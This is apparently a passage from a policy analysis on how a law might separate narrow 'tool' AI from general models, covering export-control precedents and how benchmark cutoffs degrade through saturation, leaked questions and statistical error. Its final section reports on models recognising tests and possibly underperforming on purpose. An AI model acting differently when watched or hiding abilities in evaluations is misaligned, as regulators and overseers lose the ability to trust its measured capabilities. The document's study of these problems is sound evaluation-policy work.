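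| Element | Effect in export law | Use in a Tool AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Properties tied to a stated performance | Catches the item | Would show that a model is good at its declared speciality |
| Records from the time of development | Help show that a part had ordinary or general uses | Would help show that a model had one specific use |
| Advance ruling | Confirms that a part is free of the control | Could confirm that a model is narrow before its release |
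| Fixed list of minor parts | Releases bolts and wire | Could become a list of exempt types, such as weather models |
| Same part in an ordinary product | Releases the part | Would release most chatbots, which are already in ordinary products |
| Developed for both kinds of product | Releases the part | Would release a model built for both medicine and general use |
| No particular use in mind | Releases the part | Would release the very models the law is meant to catch |

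The first four elements carry over to a Tool AI law, but the records would have to show the opposite of what they show now. For example, a marketing plan that names no particular customer helps a chip maker under export controls, but it would be evidence against an AI developer.

Advance rulings would especially help small firms, which could learn a model's status before spending money on a launch. Under one existing procedure, a company can ask for a ruling that its part does not warrant the control, and the Commerce, Defense and State departments must all agree. Models change more often than aircraft parts, so a ruling would have to specify which updates it covered. Under export law, improvements in the reliability or cost of a part already in production do not count as new development, but a new version with different basic performance or capability does. By analogy, a ruling on a transcription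 model could remain valid if the developer made the model faster, but lapse if the developer trained it to answer questions.

### Can a developer choose its purpose?

A developer who knows the law can write down whatever purpose gives the best legal result. Export officials guard against this by requiring documents from the development period, so a company can't invent a purpose once a dispute begins. They consider those documents together, so one convenient memo doesn't outweigh a contract that contradicts it. The broad definition of knowledge also makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know about an obvious use.

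AI developers keep records that reveal more about what a model was designed for than a marketing plan does. These include the mix of training data, the tasks used in later training and the benchmarks the company used to choose between versions. If a supposed legal assistant was trained on chemistry, film scripts and tax returns, these records would show it. This evidence works well for a model that one company trained from scratch but badly for a fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuning company's records do not show what came from the original model.

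The test is easy to apply to foundation models because their developers had no particular use in mind, so the models count as general. California's definition already includes a condition of this kind.

The test is harder to apply when a second company adapts a model for its own purpose. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. If lawmakers applied that principle to AI, a few hours of fine-tuning could turn a general model into a new one that officially counts as specialised. To prevent this, they would have to reject the principle for AI models or presume that any model derived from a general model is also general.

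Models also acquire abilities that nobody planned, as when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at breaking into software during broad training. The "peculiarly responsible" test can cover such abilities, because it requires only that the properties result from development, whether or not the developer intended them. The releases are less suited to them, because they can exempt software on the basis of its developer's plans, regardless of what it turned out to do. Under either step, officials still have to discover the ability, and design documents won't mention it if the designers didn't expect it.

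A developer's statement of purpose is good evidence of how general a model is if the model was trained from scratch for one job, as AlphaFold was, and can spare the developer a round of tests. It is weaker evidence for a product built on a language model, because it mostly describes what the developer hopes to sell.

### What export officials did with AI models

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an export control for AI models based on training compute rather than purpose. Its *Framework*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new control-list entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance. Exporters would have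 needed a licence for every destination.

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Models with published weights were exempt because export law does not apply to published software and technology. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a model that a company derived from one of these was controlled only if its additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The second condition would have mattered only once that leading model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train (2.5 × 10^25 ÷ 0.25).

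The danger BIS described in the rule fits a purpose test better than a compute threshold. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts produce weapons. Such a specialised model might need far less than 10^26 operations, in which case the entry would not have covered it.

The rule never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS formally rescinded it eighteen months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

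In the meantime, the government found another way to control two general models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Officials were worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement. It withdrew the whole requirement in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

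The letter did not make the link between an item and a controlled use that the "specially designed" test requires. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and it controls only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. Mayer Brown notes that the letter identified no item for which the models were necessary. The department also could not rely on a control-list entry for the models because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes, BIS had already dropped the only entry that would have covered model weights.

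Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a narrower theory that the controlled technology is the model's dangerous output. An answer that supplied a missing step in a cyberattack tool could count as technology, while the same model's advice on a recipe would not. This theory would restore the link to a specific use and apply equally to narrow and general models. But Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models themselves, not their outputs.

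It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export at all. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter in June 2026, arguing that it exceeded the department's legal powers. The department withdrew its demand a week later, so the letter is a weak precedent for controlling general models.

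By late 2026, BIS had returned to controlling the chips that developers need. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also contains a small purpose test. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The same chips can train a language model, however, so the data centre has to know what its customer is running.

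## Keeping a cutoff valid as tests and models change

Design records cannot reveal abilities that nobody planned, so even a regulator that relies on them will have to test some models. But a test cutoff that classifies models correctly when the regulator chooses it may misclassify them a year later, because models have reached the top of the scale, the questions have leaked into training data, or better test setups have raised the scores.

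### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the top of the scale, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly saturated. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error to expect from a limited number of questions:

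- Standard error of a score s = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ √n), where n is the number of questions.
- R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the gap.
- Saturation index = e^(−R²), with 0.7 or more counting as high.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best 90 percent. The standard error of this 2-point gap is 7.2 points, R is 0.28, and the index is 0.93.

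Akhtar and colleagues replaced the n in the usual standard error formula with √n so that the number of questions would not dominate the results, because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands. With the usual formula, the standard error in the example falls to 1.3 points and the index to 0.09, which counts as low. When they applied that formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the ranking hardly changed. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula. The evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others is firmer, including the finding that those with more questions were less saturated.

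Saturation most harms rules that compare a model with the current leaders, because those rules only work if the leaders still get some questions wrong. It matters less for a generality cutoff near the level of the median adult. If every frontier model scores 98 percent on a test with a cutoff of 50 percent, they all pass and a chess engine still fails, as they should.

A fixed cutoff also avoids most of the rising cost of new questions, since it needs questions of about the same difficulty every year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that questions able to separate frontier models become more and more expensive as the models improve, because few experts can write them. On one platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, the premium over people's usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

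### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from public projects. Hobbhahn and colleagues included a 50-problem subset among the six benchmarks they recommended in 2025. By February 2026, OpenAI, which created the benchmark, considered it useless for measuring frontier models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. The flawed problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that could not solve any of them legitimately would score at most 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent.

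The other reason was leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A legal cutoff of 85 percent would therefore have partly measured what models remembered.

Leaks can also change how models rank. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and let them keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, including, in one case, a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, one of the four tests in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong.

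| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 percent, which almost certainly understates its programming ability. But if the cutoff were 75, a regulator could not tell from these figures whether ERNIE should pass.

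It is difficult to detect whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found no consistently reliable method. Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data isn't enough to prevent leaks, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), because paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions remain.

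### Better test setups

Scores can also rise when neither the model nor the questions have changed. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software, working environment and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives each version of the setup a number and lists its conditions, such as the tools available, the token limit and a ban on internet access.

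A regulator could fix these conditions in the same way, which would make results comparable and help prevent accidents like DeepSeek-R1's failure to finish its answers. But the way people use models gradually changes, and tests run under the old conditions then understate what newer models can do. For tests of agents, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a basic set of tools (a command line, Python and a file editor) and want the regulator to update it as common practice changes. After each update, the regulator would have to retest the models near the cutoff or decide that their old results are still valid.

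### Error near the line

Even a test with new, sound questions only samples the questions an evaluator could ask. Suppose a model would get 52 percent of all such questions right and the cutoff is 50 percent. With 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. The model's true rate is 0.4 standard errors above the cutoff, so the model has about a 34 percent chance of scoring below it.

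| Number of questions | Standard error | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 39% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.2% |

Errors accumulate when a model has to pass in several domains. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing in each of four domains passes in all four only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If three passes are enough, it qualifies 95 percent of the time. In practice, the results would not be fully independent, since a bad test setup can lower every score.

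Benchmark developers seldom publish the information needed for such calculations. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16 percent gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

### A grey zone and a second test

A regulator can reduce these errors by retesting models that score near the cutoff. For example, it could give every model 100 questions, accept any score below 40 or above 60 percent as final, and give the remaining models 1,000 new questions. The model with a true rate of 52 percent would nearly always need the longer test, and its overall chance of a wrong result would fall from 34 to about 10 percent. A model with a true rate of 75 percent would need the longer test less than once in a thousand times.

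The regulator should fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, a developer that wanted its 52 percent model to count as narrow could run the short test three times and submit the lowest score, which would be below the cutoff 72 percent of the time. The law also needs a default for models that are still too close to the cutoff to classify after the second test.

Second tests take time and money, and evaluators are short of both. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that compute costs are soaring and that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release.

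### Private questions

Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing how the evaluators choose them, who writes them and how the evaluators check for leaks. But a developer cannot challenge a question it has never seen, so an independent panel would have to review disputed questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public if developers test their own models, but they would let the regulator use hidden questions as a check.

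Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, and a test can become too easy even if its questions don't leak. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides better evidence that new questions help. Researchers hid one of the options in multiple-choice questions and asked three frontier models to guess it. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, whose options they may have seen before. Writing good private questions is expensive, and OpenAI describes its own use of experts for this as resource-intensive.

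### Linking old and new tests

When a regulator replaces a test, the same cutoff may become easier or harder to reach. Anchor questions, which appear in both versions, help measure the difference. Suppose last year's models averaged 60 percent on the old test and this year's models averaged 70 percent on the new one. On the anchor questions, last year's models averaged 60 percent and this year's averaged 75. The average rose by 15 points on the anchor questions but by only 10 from the old test to the new one, so the new test is about 5 points harder. A cutoff of 50 percent should therefore drop to about 45.

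Anchor questions are also the oldest in the test and the most likely to have leaked. If leaks account for 5 of those 15 points, the two tests are equally difficult, and lowering the cutoff would let some weaker models pass.

A regulator can check for this by giving the new test to old models, whose training ended before anyone wrote the new questions. If the old models average 60 percent on both tests, the cutoff should stay where it is. The check requires developers to keep old models available, including some that score near the cutoff.

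### Regular revision and advance notice

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose reviewing the benchmarks, cutoffs and test instructions every six months. They would replace a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of its maximum score. The regulator could lower that maximum to allow for faulty questions. Without that adjustment, SWE-bench Verified would not have met the condition for replacement in February 2026.

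Frequent reviews make sense when models can go from near zero to a perfect score in eight months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. But a developer whose training run lasts eight months would face one or two revisions before the run finished, and it could not reliably predict its model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting capability from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, is still "elusive".

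A law could ease this conflict by treating new questions and new standards differently. The regulator could replace questions at any time, as long as it linked the tests and kept the standard equally difficult. It could change the standard only after a notice period, and the new standard would not apply to training runs already under way. Developers would know the standard in advance, but not whether their model would meet it. They could use planned training compute as a provisional guide. However, some models would keep an outdated classification, and a developer could start a run early to avoid a stricter standard.

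The six-month schedule was designed for the EU's systemic-risk tier, whose cutoff has to rise as the most advanced models improve. A cutoff between narrow and general models doesn't need to rise with them, so a regulator could renew the test questions every six months and keep the same cutoff for years.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated tests of how the model chooses to behave. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises such a test may behave better than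 usual, or worse because its actions will have no real consequences.

These figures do not show how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models and found that "evaluation awareness" covers at least three loosely related traits. Much of the models' apparent skill at detecting tests was sensitivity to benchmark format.

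Anthropic's tests concern conduct, so the 43 percent figure does not show that models hide their abilities in tests of breadth. Most breadth tests are obviously tests, and models still get very high scores on many of them. A good score is also hard to fake if the questions are new, because a model can't repeatedly do a task well without having the ability.

A low score is less conclusive, since a model may fail to show an ability it has because it detected the test or its developer trained it to do badly. If a model does much worse in one domain than its other results predict, the regulator could test that domain again in a different format and compare the results with records of ordinary use. A customer-service model that fails a translation test but translates customers' messages every day should count as able to translate.
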